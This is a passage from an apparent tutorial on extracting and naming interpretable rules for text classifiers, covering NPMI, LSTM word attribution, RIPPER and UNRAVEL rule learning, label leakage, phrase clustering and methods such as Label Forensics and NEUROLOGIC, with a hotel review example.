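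The owner can't try every phrase. An 80-token review contains about 1,500 skipgrams of one to four words with at most two words left out, so 3,000 reviews contain about 4.6 million. Combining phrases into rules makes the search much larger, since even 5,000 candidate phrases form 12.5 million pairs and 20.8 billion triples. Most phrases are also very rare, and a phrase that appears in only one review matches the classifier's label for that review perfectly. A search for phrases that fit the labels would therefore mostly return phrases that fit by chance.

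Association scores and attribution scores can each narrow the search. Association scores measure how often a phrase and a predicted label occur together. They require only the texts and the predicted labels, so they work even on a closed model. Attribution scores usually require access to the model's internals or many extra runs.

### Association with the predicted label

A common association score is normalised pointwise mutual information. For a phrase $p$ and a predicted label $y$,

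$$\mathrm{NPMI}(p,y)=\frac{\log_2\dfrac{P(p,y)}{P(p)\,P(y)}}{-\log_2 P(p,y)}$$

$P(p,y)$ is the share of reviews that contain the phrase and get the label. The numerator, pointwise mutual information (PMI), compares this share with the share we would expect if the phrase and the label were unrelated. Dividing PMI by $-\log_2 P(p,y)$ keeps the result between −1 and 1, where 0 means no association and 1 means the two always occur together.

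Suppose the classifier labels 1,000 of the 3,000 reviews negative, and "won't be back" appears in 60 reviews, 54 of them labelled negative. Then $P(p,y)=54/3000=0.018$. If the phrase and the label were unrelated, we would expect $P(p,y)$ to be $0.02\times\tfrac13=0.0067$. The ratio of the two is 2.7, and its base-2 logarithm is 1.43. Dividing by $-\log_2 0.018=5.80$ gives an NPMI of 0.25.

The textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* warns that the plain score is biased towards rare events. If "broken kettle lid" appears in only one review, which the classifier labels negative, its PMI is 1.58, higher than the 1.43 for "won't be back". Normalising lowers the score for "broken kettle lid" to 0.14 and correctly ranks it below "won't be back".

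Even after normalising, a rare phrase can score higher than a common one with far stronger evidence behind it. A phrase that appears in three reviews, all labelled negative, has an NPMI of 0.16, while a phrase that appears in 300 reviews, half of them labelled negative, has an NPMI of only 0.14. Chance alone would make about 100 of those 300 reviews negative, and 150 is six standard deviations above that. Three unrelated reviews will all be negative one time in 27, so if 100,000 phrases have nothing to do with the label and appear in exactly three reviews each, about 3,700 of them will appear only in negative reviews.

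The usual remedy is a minimum support, which discards every phrase that appears in fewer than, say, 20 reviews. The chance that 20 reviews containing an unrelated phrase are all negative is less than one in a billion. It's best to count reviews instead of occurrences, because one guest can write "never again" six times. The appendix also describes a softer correction, which adds a small constant to every count and so shrinks the scores of rare pairs the most. With either method, the owner loses rare phrases that matter, such as "bedbugs" in a hotel that has had four cases.

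Association also can't separate phrases that occur in the same reviews, such as "filthy" and "refund". Both will score highly even if the classifier responds to only one of them.

### Splitting an LSTM's output into words

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, looked for phrases inside the model. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reads a text one word at a time and keeps a memory vector $c_t$, which it updates at each word:

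$$c_t=f_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,\tilde c_t,\qquad h_T=o_T\odot\tanh(c_T)$$

The forget gate $f_t$ holds numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory remains, and $i_t\tilde c_t$ is what the new word adds. After the last word, $T$, the output gate $o_T$ turns the memory into the vector $h_T$. The probability of label $i$ is proportional to $\exp(W_i h_T)$, where $W_i$ is a row of learned weights.

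The memory starts at zero, so $\tanh(c_T)$ equals the sum of the changes in $\tanh(c)$ from one word to the next. The exponential of a sum is a product, which gives each word $j$ its own factor:

$$\exp(W_i h_T)=\prod_{j=1}^{T}\beta_{i,j},\qquad \beta_{i,j}=\exp\!\big(W_i(o_T\odot(\tanh c_j-\tanh c_{j-1}))\big)$$

A factor of 1 means the word made no difference to label $i$, and a factor of 2 means it doubled the label's unnormalised score.

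This measure gives a word credit for information that the network later forgets. Take a memory with a single number and suppose $W_i o_T = 2$ for the negative label. "Dull" raises the memory from 0 to 1, "but" multiplies it by 0.1 and adds nothing, and the remaining words leave it alone. "Dull" then gets a factor of $\exp(2\tanh 1)=4.6$, and "but" gets 0.27 for undoing most of it. Murdoch and Szlam's second measure counts only what survives to the end. It writes the final memory as a sum of contributions,

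$$c_T=\sum_{j=1}^{T} e_{j,T},\qquad e_{j,T}=\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{T} f_k\Big)\, i_j\,\tilde c_j$$

and replaces $c_j$ in the formula for $\beta$ with the running total of these contributions. "Dull" now gets a factor of 1.2 and "but" gets exactly 1. With this measure, most of the words in Murdoch and Szlam's examples received factors close to 1, while the first measure gave noisier scores.

Under both measures, the size of a word's score depends partly on its position in the text, because the tanh function flattens as the memory fills. If two words each add 1 to a memory that starts empty, the first gets a factor of 4.6 and the second only 1.5.

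### From word scores to a list of phrases

To score a phrase, Murdoch and Szlam multiply the factors of its words, average the product over all the phrase's occurrences, and compare the two labels:

$$S_1(p)=\frac{\text{average of }\prod_{j\in p}\beta_{1,j}}{\text{average of }\prod_{j\in p}\beta_{2,j}},\qquad S_2(p)=\frac{1}{S_1(p)}$$

The phrase's score is the larger of the two ratios, and its label is the one that ratio favors. For example, if "never again" has an average factor of 4 for the negative label and 0.4 for the positive label, it's a negative phrase with a score of 4 / 0.4 = 10. To avoid scoring every phrase, Murdoch and Szlam considered only runs of words that all had factors above 1.1 for the same label, which gave them patterns of one to five words.

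They then turned the ranked patterns into a decision list. Each condition is a single phrase that must match the text exactly, and the highest-ranked phrase that appears in a text decides its label. For reviews of restaurants and other businesses on Yelp, the top negative patterns included "worst customer service ever", "won't be back" and "never go back there".

Murdoch and Szlam tested the method on 38,000 Yelp reviews, 1,821 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), and WikiMovies, a set of questions about films. For WikiMovies, the LSTM reads articles and picks the name or term that answers the question, and the patterns are phrases that end in the answer, such as "written by" followed by a name. They also tried ranking patterns by gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a word's vector changes slightly.

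| Accuracy on the true answers | Yelp | SST | WikiMovies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.3% | 87.3% | 80.1% |
| Patterns, counting only what survives | 86.5% | 76.2% | 74.3% |
| Patterns, ignoring later forgetting | 81.2% | 77.4% | 69.4% |
| Patterns from gradients | 65.0% | 68.0% | 57.4% |

Correcting for forgetting helped most on Yelp, whose reviews average 160 words and so give the network more time to forget. It did not improve results on SST, whose texts are single sentences. A simple word-counting classifier from earlier work had reached 82.6% on SST, higher than any of the pattern lists.

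These figures are all accuracies, so they don't measure the patterns' fidelity to the LSTM, but with two labels they set limits on it. On Yelp, the LSTM is wrong on 4.7% of reviews and the patterns on 13.5%. The two disagree on 8.8% of reviews if the patterns repeat all of the LSTM's errors and on 18.2% if they share none, so fidelity is between 81.8% and 91.2%. On SST, it is between 63.5% and 88.9%. The "less than 6% error" with which Murdoch and Szlam say their patterns approximate the WikiMovies LSTM is also a gap between two accuracies. The patterns and the LSTM could give the same answer to anywhere from 54.4% to 94.2% of the questions.

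The pattern lists often go wrong because a phrase's meaning depends on its context. Murdoch and Szlam collected sentences that the LSTM classified correctly and the patterns did not. One negative review calls its film "a great subject for a movie" that Hollywood has squandered, and the list labels it positive because it contains "is a great". The list makes the same error with "witty dialogue" in a complaint about how a film treats a classic's witty dialogue, and with "gets the job done" in faint praise for "a sleepy afternoon rental". It labels another review negative because it contains "mess", although the reviewer calls the film gorgeous and mind-blowing.

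These errors follow from the design. The LSTM may well have given "is a great" little weight in that sentence, but the list stores only the phrase's average score. The list also stops at the first match, so it never reaches "squandered". A scorecard could let the two phrases offset each other.

### The 2018 rules for newsgroup posts

A list of single phrases can't express a rule that requires two conditions together. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018), in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, used attribution scores as input to a learner that combines conditions. The classifier they explained sorted posts from four science groups of the 20 Newsgroups collection into space, medicine, electronics and cryptography. Its input was the word frequencies in each post, without word order.

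For every post, they took the gradient of the predicted class's output with respect to each word's frequency, multiplied it by the frequency, and kept only the sign. A word therefore has the value 1 if it supports the predicted class, −1 if it counts against that class, and 0 if it is absent. They selected 1,000 words and ran RIPPER, an algorithm that grows rules one condition at a time and then prunes them. Many of the rules are easy to understand. One classifies a post as being about electronics if "circuit" has the value 1, and it matched the classifier on all 32 posts it covered.

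The rules reproduced the classifier's predictions with an average F-score of 0.80 across the four classes. An F-score combines precision (how often a rule that fires agrees with the classifier) with recall (the share of a class's posts that the rules find). Precision averaged 0.95 and recall 0.69, so the rules usually agreed with the classifier when they fired but missed nearly a third of the posts.

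Fidelity on new posts is probably lower than this 0.80. Sushil and colleagues fitted and scored the rules on the same predictions, and kept the best of many runs with different settings and 50 random seeds. Scores varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 10% to 18% depending on the class. They chose the best run because they wanted to describe these predictions, not transfer the rules to others.

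They also compared the chosen rules with others that scored within 1% of them. For cryptography, on average only half of the rules matched exactly, but the rule sets gave the same label to 97% of posts. An owner who treats one of these sets as the classifier's reasoning might have seen quite different rules after another run.

### UNRAVEL

In 2020, Sushil and colleagues extended the method to LSTMs that read words in order. Their pipeline, UNRAVEL, scores its rules on held-out texts.

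1. Score each word by multiplying its embedding by the gradient of the predicted class's output, number by number, and adding up the results. For an embedding of (2, −1) and a gradient of (0.3, 0.1), the score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. This roughly estimates how much the output would fall if the word's vector were zero.
2. Score each skipgram of one to four words, with at most two left out, by the average score of its words. Keep the 50 largest scores in each document, ignoring signs.
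3. Keep the 5,000 skipgrams with the largest total scores over the training set.
4. Replace each score with one of five levels: strongly negative (−−), weakly negative (−), absent (0), weakly positive (+) or strongly positive (++).
5. Give these levels and the classifier's predictions to PART, an algorithm that builds partial decision trees and turns their branches into a decision list.

To test the pipeline on a problem with a known answer, Sushil and colleagues built synthetic patient records out of sentences from real hospital notes. Each of 50,000 documents had one sentence about an infection, six about signs of inflammation such as a racing heart, and ten others. Another 20,000 documents mentioned none of these. A document counted as septic if a language-processing tool found that the infection and at least two of the signs were not negated. The phrase "no signs of infection", for example,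 negates the infection.

They first checked the word scores against the words that had determined each label. In the three classifiers with full figures, the top-ranked words included between about a third and a half of those words, a better result than two other ways of combining gradients gave. Some of the misses don't matter, because the reference list included words, such as "signs", that the classifier could safely ignore.

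The rules matched four LSTMs with fidelities of 98.2% to 99.97%. When Sushil and colleagues instead gave the rule learner frequent skipgrams marked only as present or absent, fidelity was between 75.7% and 84.3%. One of UNRAVEL's rules for the most accurate LSTM labels a document septic if "infection", "hyperglycemia" and "altered" (from "altered mental status") are all strongly positive and several phrases such as "no infection" are absent. This rule closely resembles the true labelling rule.

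Results on real texts were more mixed. SST2 is the two-label version of SST, and Anchors is another method for finding words that determine a prediction.

| Texts | UNRAVEL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge notes | 97.9%, 16 rules | Frequent skipgrams: 61.7%, 825 rules |
| Other hospital notes | 77.3%, 196 rules | Frequent skipgrams: did not finish |
| SST2 | 80.2%, 87 rules | Anchors: 70.3%, 10 rules |

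These percentages are F-scores averaged over the two labels, not the percentage of labels that match. The difference is large for sepsis. If a classifier labels 10% of patients septic, a single rule that labels everyone healthy agrees with it 90% of the time but has an average F-score of 47%.

UNRAVEL did best when the classifier could use discharge notes, which made the task easy because most septic patients' notes mention sepsis directly. Without those notes, UNRAVEL needed 196 rules, too many for most people to read. The Anchors rules for SST2 are short but useless as explanations. One labels a sentence negative if it contains "the", and another labels a sentence positive if it contains "a".

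### Whether the prediction leaks into the rules

UNRAVEL has a weakness in its first step. It computes each gradient for the class that the classifier predicted, so a positive level means "supports the predicted label", whichever label that is. With two labels, the probabilities $p_+$ and $p_-$ add up to 1, so for any word vector $e$,

$$\frac{\partial p_-}{\partial e}=-\frac{\partial p_+}{\partial e}$$

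A word's score for the negative label is therefore the exact opposite of its score for the positive label.

Suppose the word "breakfast" pushes the hotel's classifier very slightly towards positive in every review. The word gets a plus in reviews that the classifier labels positive, because it supports the prediction, and a minus in reviews labelled negative, because it counts against the prediction. The rules "breakfast plus, positive" and "breakfast minus, negative" then match the classifier on every review that mentions breakfast, even though the word has almost no effect on the predictions, because the sign already encodes the predicted label.

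The published rules show signs of this. In the 2018 newsgroup rules, the first condition for electronics is that "just" has the value −1 and "use" has the value 1. This condition was right on all 24 posts it covered. According to Sushil and colleagues, −1 means that "just" makes electronics less likely. It would be odd for evidence against electronics to identify electronics posts, unless the sign also reveals which class the classifier chose.

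The UNRAVEL rules for discharge notes look more sensible, but the same problem could affect them. One rule labels a note septic if the phrase "sepsis major surgical" is strongly positive, and it was right 209 times out of 209. If the phrase always pushes towards septic, it can be positive only in notes that the classifier has already labelled septic. The condition then amounts to "the note contains this phrase and the classifier labelled the note septic", so the rule can't be wrong.

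Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) studied a related leak in *Don't be fooled*. They proved that explanations computed for the predicted class can make that class look more likely than it is, because they can leave out words that support other classes. They also proved that such explanations don't leak the true label on average, since they depend only on the text. This doesn't help UNRAVEL, because its rules are meant to reproduce the predicted label, not the true one. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) shows that a system that selects words for a second model can also leak the label through its choice of words, whatever they mean. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) cites evidence that this can produce unrealistically high performance even when the selected words are irrelevant. UNRAVEL would have this problem too if it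 recorded a phrase as absent whenever the phrase wasn't in the document's top 50, but its paper says that 0 means the phrase isn't in the document.

It's hard to tell how much the leak contributed to UNRAVEL's fidelity. For one synthetic classifier, two rules reached 99.97%, while the present-or-absent rules needed 26 to reach 83.2%. Fifteen pairs of inflammation signs can make a document septic, so two rules seem far too few, unless this classifier had learned a shortcut. Single words also worked as well as skipgrams, although a single word can't show whether "infection" was negated, so the levels must have carried that information. But a complete leak should have produced near-perfect fidelity on real texts too, and UNRAVEL reached only 77.3% and 80.2% on two of them.

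Rules fitted to the same 5,000 skipgrams, marked only as present or absent, still need to be tested. Sushil and colleagues' comparison used the most frequent skipgrams instead, so it changed both which phrases were included and what information the rules had about each one. Another option is to compute every gradient for one fixed label, such as negative. Jethani and colleagues recommend a fixed class when the aim is to learn what raises or lowers that class's probability. This stops the signs from flipping with the prediction, but the scores still come from running the classifier on the text being explained, and the combined scores may approximate its output.

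The hotel's owner can avoid the problem by using attribution scores only to choose phrases, then basing the rules on which phrases a review contains. Fidelity may fall, but anyone can check the conditions against the text.

### Phrase attribution for transformers

Murdoch and Szlam's formulas depend on the LSTM's memory, which transformers such as BERT don't have. Gradients work on transformers, but averaging word scores, as UNRAVEL does, misses the effect of combining words. For example, "not interesting" is negative even though "interesting" is positive. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, token scores similarly highlighted isolated words or function words and missed medical expressions such as "chronic kidney disease".

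Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, score a whole phrase at once. Their simplest method, Sampling and Occlusion, replaces the words around the phrase with alternatives from a language model, and measures how much the classifier's score $s$ changes when padding replaces the phrase:

$$\phi(p)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[s(\text{context}_k\text{ with }p)-s(\text{context}_k\text{ without }p)\big]$$

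Suppose the classifier's positive score for a review containing "never again" is −2.0, −1.0 and −1.5 in three sampled contexts, and 0.5, 0.8 and −0.1 in the same contexts without the phrase. The phrase changes the score by −2.5, −1.8 and −1.4, so its own score is the average, −1.9. Averaging over contexts estimates the phrase's general effect, which suits a rule that applies wherever the phrase appears. A second method, Sampling and Contextual Decomposition, tracks the phrase's contribution through the network's layers instead of deleting the phrase.

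Jin and colleagues compared the scores with people's sentiment ratings of phrases from SST-2. For BERT, the correlation was 0.66 with Sampling and Occlusion, 0.60 with the layer-by-layer method, and 0.41 when they deleted phrases without varying the context. For an LSTM, Sampling and Occlusion and the layer-by-layer method both reached about 0.56, but giving the model the phrase on its own did equally well, so the new methods seem most useful for transformers. Agreement with human ratings doesn't show that the scores describe the classifier correctly, because when BERT gets a phrase's sentiment wrong, a correct score should differ from the human rating.

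They also extracted a rule from an LSTM that identifies relationships between people. Under this rule, the words "a sister" followed by a person's name indicate siblings. This was a single example, and they didn't measure how well a full set of such rules would reproduce the model.

The method takes a lot of computation. Jin and colleagues used 20 contexts for each occurrence of a phrase, which requires 40 runs of the classifier. Scoring every skipgram in the hotel's 3,000 reviews would take more than 180 million runs. If the owner first uses NPMI and a minimum support to select 2,000 phrases, then scores five occurrences of each, the total falls to 400,000. Replacing a phrase with padding also leaves broken text unlike anything in the training data, so the highest-scoring phrases still need to be tested with natural rewordings.

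A phrase's average score can hide the kind of misfire that Murdoch and Szlam found, so it helps to also record how often the phrase supports its label. If "is a great" supports the positive label in 70% of its occurrences, the owner might lengthen the phrase, give it a small weight in a scorecard, or add an exception.

Exceptions also appear in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025), which extracted rules from GPT-2 small, a model that predicts the next word and isn't a classifier. The study used the weights of the model's attention layers to calculate which pairs of earlier and current tokens activate a given feature, meaning a direction in the layer's output. One feature responds to "if" followed later by "then", a pattern called a skipgram. Around 100 such rules described most features well, though less so in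 later layers. The test compared each feature's strongest activations with cases of no activation, so it left out the harder cases in between.

Friedman and colleagues also found absence rules, in which one token suppresses a feature that another would activate, and a few counting rules, which depend on how often something appears. They point out that people easily miss such rules when they look only at texts that activate the feature. The owner should therefore look for phrases that cancel others. For example, comparing the reviews that contain "is a great" and get a negative label with those that contain it and get a positive one should reveal words like "squandered".

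### Merging phrases that mean the same

After these steps, the owner may have several hundred phrases, many with the same meaning. "Won't be back", "never again" and "not coming back" would each need a separate rule covering few reviews. Matching by shared words would group the wrong phrases together, because "won't be back" shares two words with "be back soon" and none with "never again".

Contextual vectors can group phrases by meaning instead. For each occurrence $o$ of a phrase $p$, the owner runs the model on the whole review, takes the vectors $h_t$ of the phrase's tokens, and averages them. Averaging again over the set of occurrences $O_p$ gives one vector for the phrase:

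$$v_p=\frac{1}{|O_p|}\sum_{o\in O_p}\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t\in o}h_t$$

Here $|o|$ is the number of tokens in the occurrence. Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, one for the topic of returning and one for tone, and "won't be back" is (0.9, −0.8), "never again" is (0.6, −0.9) and "be back soon" is (0.9, 0.7). The cosine similarity between "won't be back" and "never again" is 0.97, but between "won't be back" and "be back soon" it is only 0.18. Any of the algorithms used for sentences can cluster the phrase vectors. The choice of layer matters here too, because every negative phrase may end up in one cluster if the vectors come from the classifier's last layers.

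Merging also keeps some rare phrases that would otherwise be lost. If the owner requires each phrase to appear in at least 20 reviews before clustering, three ways of saying "never again" that appear in 12, 9 and 7 reviews are all dropped. It works better to keep phrases that appear in at least five reviews, cluster them, and then require each cluster to appear in at least 20. If the finished cluster appears in 150 reviews, 138 of them labelled negative, its NPMI is 0.33, compared with 0.25 for "won't be back" alone, and it covers 5% of reviews instead of 2%.

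Nested phrases can make a cluster seem more varied than it is. If "won't be" appears in 64 reviews and 60 of them contain "won't be back", the shorter phrase matches only four more reviews, and those matches may be wrong. The owner can drop a phrase when a longer one accounts for nearly all its occurrences.

Averaging over occurrences can also hide a second meaning. "Never again" is praise in "Never again will I stay anywhere else." If one occurrence in ten has the vector (0.6, 0.9) and the rest have (0.6, −0.9), the average is (0.6, −0.72), which falls among the complaints. Clustering the occurrences separately would reveal the one that differs. The owner could then list "never again will I stay anywhere else" as an exception, or drop "never again" if its occurrences are evenly split between praise and complaint.

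The finished cluster can serve as a condition in two ways. A review can match if it contains any phrase on the list, which a person can check without the model, but this misses new wordings. Alternatively, a review can match if any of its phrases has a vector close enough to the cluster's centre. This finds more new wordings and would catch "the last time we ever stay here", but someone then has to check which other phrases it matches.

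## Naming the clusters and checking the names

Software applies a rule by checking whether a sentence's vector lies close enough to a cluster's centre, without using the cluster's name. If the owner renamed the cluster "complaints about price" to "complaints about noise", the rules would give every review the same label as before, and their fidelity would not change. But someone reading the rules sees only the name, so a wrong name misleads them about what makes a rule fire. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026), which studies clusters inside language models, therefore treats its machine-written names as hypotheses and keeps them out of the measures it uses to find the clusters.

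Suppose cluster 17 holds 600 of the 15,000 sentences in the hotel's building set. In 330 of them, guests say the room cost too much. Another 180 report billing mistakes, such as "They charged my card twice", and 90 complain that the hotel kept a deposit. Someone who reads the ten sentences nearest the centre might see only complaints about the room rate and name the cluster "complaints about price". That name fits only 55% of the members. An owner who trusted it might cut the room rate, even though nearly half of the sentences that trigger the rule are about billing mistakes or deposits.

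The name also covers sentences outside the cluster. "Nine euros for a coffee!" is a complaint about price, but its vector may lie in a cluster about breakfast, and then the rule for the price cluster won't fire.

The table shows what four common ways of naming might produce for this cluster.

| Way of naming | Possible name | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Most distinctive words | price, charged, card, paid | Whether guests are praising or complaining |
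| Nearest example sentence | "The room was far too expensive." | Members far from the centre |
| Known category | Value for money | Anything the list of categories leaves out |
| Language model's summary | Complaints about price | Members that don't fit the summary |

### Distinctive words and nearest sentences

Distinctive words appear much more often inside the cluster than outside it. An association score such as NPMI finds them with little computation and gives the same result every time. But a list of words omits the sentences around them, so "price" could come from "great price" or "shocking price". As with PEACH's word clouds, the words also describe the texts in a group rather than the test that put them there. A single word can be an especially poor guide. When Gao and colleagues refitted their scorecards using only the cases where a condition held but the word that named it was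 absent from the text, fidelity was still 88.6%.

People also see meaning in word lists too easily. In *Human-Interpretable Clustering of Short-Text Using Large Language Models*, Miller and Alexander (2024) sorted 38,639 Twitter profiles into ten clusters with each of three methods, and into ten random groups for comparison. They showed 39 reviewers the top ten words and 20 profiles from each group. The reviewers rated the top words of the random groups as highly coherent too, and their ratings differed little between methods. All the profiles belonged to people who had recently mentioned Donald Trump, so even a random group had political words at the top.

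Example sentences keep the context, which is why ProtoSurE describes each prototype by its closest training sentence. But the closest sentences can be more uniform than the rest of the cluster, and they depend on which texts the owner has. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* with single neurons, which are individual numbers in BERT's sentence vectors. For each neuron, they looked for a pattern in the ten sentences that activated it most. Neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs in sentences from the website Quora, to dated historical events in sentences from Wikipedia, and to people taking things out of bags and pockets in sentences from novels.

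Other neurons behaved similarly, averaging 2.5 different patterns each across four collections of text. A hotel owner who names a cluster from booking-site reviews should therefore check the name again before applying the rules to emails. Two annotators both found a pattern in the top sentences of 80% of the neurons, but they also both found one in 14% of randomly chosen sets of ten sentences, and one of them did in another 38%.

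### Matching clusters to known categories

Instead of inventing a name, the owner can look for an existing category that contains most of the cluster's members. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* did this for seven general-purpose models, including BERT. It grouped word vectors from news articles into 1,000 clusters at each layer and compared every cluster with existing categories, such as parts of speech, word endings, types of named entity and groups of related meanings from the dictionary WordNet. A cluster $C$ matched a category $Z$ if at least 90% of the cluster's distinct words belonged to the category:

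$$\frac{|C\cap Z|}{|C|}\ge 0.9$$

The paper's formula divides by the size of the category, but its worked example only makes sense if the formula divides by the size of the cluster.

Averaged over layers, the share of clusters that matched some category ranged from 43.6% for XLNet to 72.4% for XLM-R, with 47.2% for the standard version of BERT. XLM-R's figure is high partly because the model handles many languages and cuts words into short fragments, so many of its clusters matched only because their members shared a string of letters.

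The share also depends on the sizes of the clusters and categories. A cluster containing only "good" and "great" matches "adjective" perfectly, and the paper warns that many tiny clusters would produce high but wrong scores. If 30% of all words were nouns, two words picked at random would both be nouns 9% of the time, but 20 random words would include at least 18 nouns less than once in ten million tries. Broader categories also raise the share, though a name like "verb" is less informative than "past-tense verb". When the paper merged its finer categories, for example by treating all verb forms as one category, the range rose to between 55.3% and 81.0%.

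Clusters without a match can still be meaningful. One combined countries with their adjectives, and another held verbs of similar meaning in several tenses. People can easily describe both, but neither fits a single category on the list. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) make the same objection to all fixed lists in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of methods for describing parts of language models. Such lists can miss whatever a model has learned that nobody thought to include.

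The hotel's owner could use a list of topics such as cleanliness, staff, location and value for money. Cluster 17 would not match "value for money", since only 55% of its members are about the room rate. This would show the owner that "complaints about price" is the wrong name, but it wouldn't provide a better one.

### Summaries by a language model

A language model can write a new name for a cluster rather than choose one from a list. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, the model receives up to 20 of a cluster's most frequent tokens, four passages that contain them, and ten likely next tokens. It returns a name of two to six words.

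People tend to like the names that language models give to clusters. Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, found that ChatGPT's names for clusters of word vectors were accurate, and richer in meaning than human annotators' names. For clusters from models of computer code, *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) reports that annotators accepted 95.8% of the language model's names. They preferred its names to the human-written ones for 83.2% of clusters based on meaning, but for only 38.4% of clusters based on syntax. In a blind rating in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), people gave one of the top two scores to 79% of the machine-written names and 63% of the human-written ones.

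These ratings show that the names are good summaries of the examples people saw, but not that the names fit the rest of the cluster. A language model that receives 20 sentences about room rates from cluster 17 will summarize them well, even if the rest of the cluster is about something else.

Language models also tend to name a cluster even when no name fits. Miller and Alexander told their reviewers and ChatGPT to answer "None" if a cluster had no sensible name. Many reviewers did so for one large, mixed cluster, but ChatGPT named all ten clusters from the best method. It also named one cluster after the topics of the emojis in its profiles, when what the profiles shared was their reliance on emojis. A model might similarly name a cluster of reviews written in capital letters "complaints about service".

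Feldhus and Kopf add that machine-written descriptions are often too broad and change with the wording of the request. The owner can reduce these problems by giving the language model sentences from both the centre and the edge of the cluster, plus similar sentences from outside it, and asking how those inside differ from those outside.

### Label Forensics

The same approach can name a classifier's undocumented labels. In *Label Forensics*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) assume that an investigator can send sentences to a classifier and see only the label it returns, such as "0" or "1". They build a set of typical sentences for each label, then look for a phrase that describes the set.

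To collect candidates, they work through WordNet from abstract words to specific ones, ask a language model to write a sentence for each word, and sort the sentences by the classifier's label. If a label has too few sentences, they add related words, paraphrases and examples from a collection of harmful text.

They then measure how firmly each sentence $s$ belongs to its label. One model turns the sentence into vectors, random noise of scale $\alpha$ shifts them, and a second model writes a new sentence from the result. The sentence's radius $\alpha(s)$ is the largest amount of noise at which the classifier still gives the original label to at least, say, 70% of the new versions. The full score is

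$$R(s)=\alpha(s)+\lambda\cos(z,c_y)+\gamma\Big(1-\max_{y'\neq y}\cos(z,c_{y'})\Big)$$

where $z$ is the sentence's vector, $c_y$ is the average vector for its label $y$, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are weights. A high score therefore goes to a sentence that keeps its label when reworded, resembles others with that label, and differs from those with other labels. The top-scoring sentences form the set $S_y$.

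Finally, a language model proposes short descriptions of the set. A separate model for natural language inference estimates how strongly each sentence $s$ implies a description $d$, and the description's hit rate is the share of sentences that score at least 0.6:

$$H(d)=\frac{1}{|S_y|}\sum_{s\in S_y}\mathbb{1}\big[f_{\mathrm{NLI}}(s,d)\ge 0.6\big]$$

If four sentences have scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.3 for "joy", the hit rate is 75%.

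Du and colleagues tested the method on five classifiers. They generated 100 new sentences for each label from the typical ones, and the classifiers gave the intended label to 92.24% of them on average, from 86.6% for sentiment to 96.0% for spam. This result supports the sets of sentences but doesn't test the descriptions, for which the paper gives no hit rates.

The descriptions vary in quality. For an emotion classifier they are nearly perfect, with "joy, cheerfulness" for joy and "fear, danger" for fear. But spam was described as "irrationality, trustlessness", and legitimate messages as "brightness, cleanliness". Jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a language model's safety rules, were described as "fulfillment, prerequisites". Du and colleagues consider this last one imprecise but informative, though it's hard to see how anyone could use it to recognise a jailbreak. The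 poor descriptions may be partly due to the sentences, because most of them started from dictionary words and may look nothing like real spam or jailbreaks.

A more basic flaw is that the hit rate excludes sentences with other labels, so a description as vague as "someone is describing something" could score close to 100% for every label.

Du and colleagues also tried the method on an undocumented two-label classifier from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and concluded that it separates negative from positive text. The example sentences support this, but the numerical check is weaker. Label 1 was most similar to a sentiment classifier's "very positive" label (cosine similarity 0.32), but its similarity to an emotion classifier's "anger" label was 0.28.

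### NEUROLOGIC and the names of neurons

Names are even less reliable when they are assigned after the rules are extracted and each condition is a single neuron. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) extracted rules of this kind from DistilBERT, a small six-layer version of BERT, trained to sort tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. For each neuron and emotion, it chose the activation threshold with the highest "purity", which is the share of tweets with that emotion that reach the threshold plus the share of other tweets that stay below it. A neuron that reaches its threshold on 80% of sad tweets and 10% of the rest has a purity of 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, while a useless neuron has a purity of about 1.

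A decision tree was fitted to the on-off patterns of the 15 purest neurons for each emotion. Rules from the first layer gave the correct emotion for 38.9% of tweets. Rules from the sixth layer, which used 114 combinations of about five neurons each, reached 80.58%, almost the same as the network's 80.59%.

A condition such as "neuron 298 is on" means nothing to a reader, so Geng and colleagues then looked for words to describe it. They masked one word of a tweet at a time and checked whether any neuron in the rule switched. If one did, they paired the word with a template for its position, such as "near the start", "near the end" or "after the verb". They ranked the pairs by how often masking the word switched a neuron, giving rarer words more weight.

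For the main sadness rule in the last layer, the top pairs include "sad" and "depression" near the end and "lost" after the subject. In the first layer, they are "the", "i" and "of" near the end, and in the second, they include "i" and "user" near the start. Geng and colleagues interpret the pairs from these two layers as cues about sentence structure.

A simpler explanation is that the early neurons have no meaning that these templates can express. Their average purity in the first layer is only about 1.1, so they hardly separate one emotion from the others. Masking any word changes a neuron's activation a little, which may push it across its threshold if it was close. The procedure can only describe this change as a word and a position. "Contains 'the' near the end" is also useless as a name because it fits a huge number of tweets that aren't sad.

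The last layer's names are much better, but the positions in them still add little, because "sad" appears near the start, near the end, after the subject and after the verb. When Geng and colleagues used the named rules to find sad tweets, they got an F1 score of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for a published dictionary of emotional words. An F1 score for one emotion isn't comparable with accuracy over four, but this one is low enough to suggest that the naming lost much of what the neurons detect.

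### Testing a name on unseen sentences

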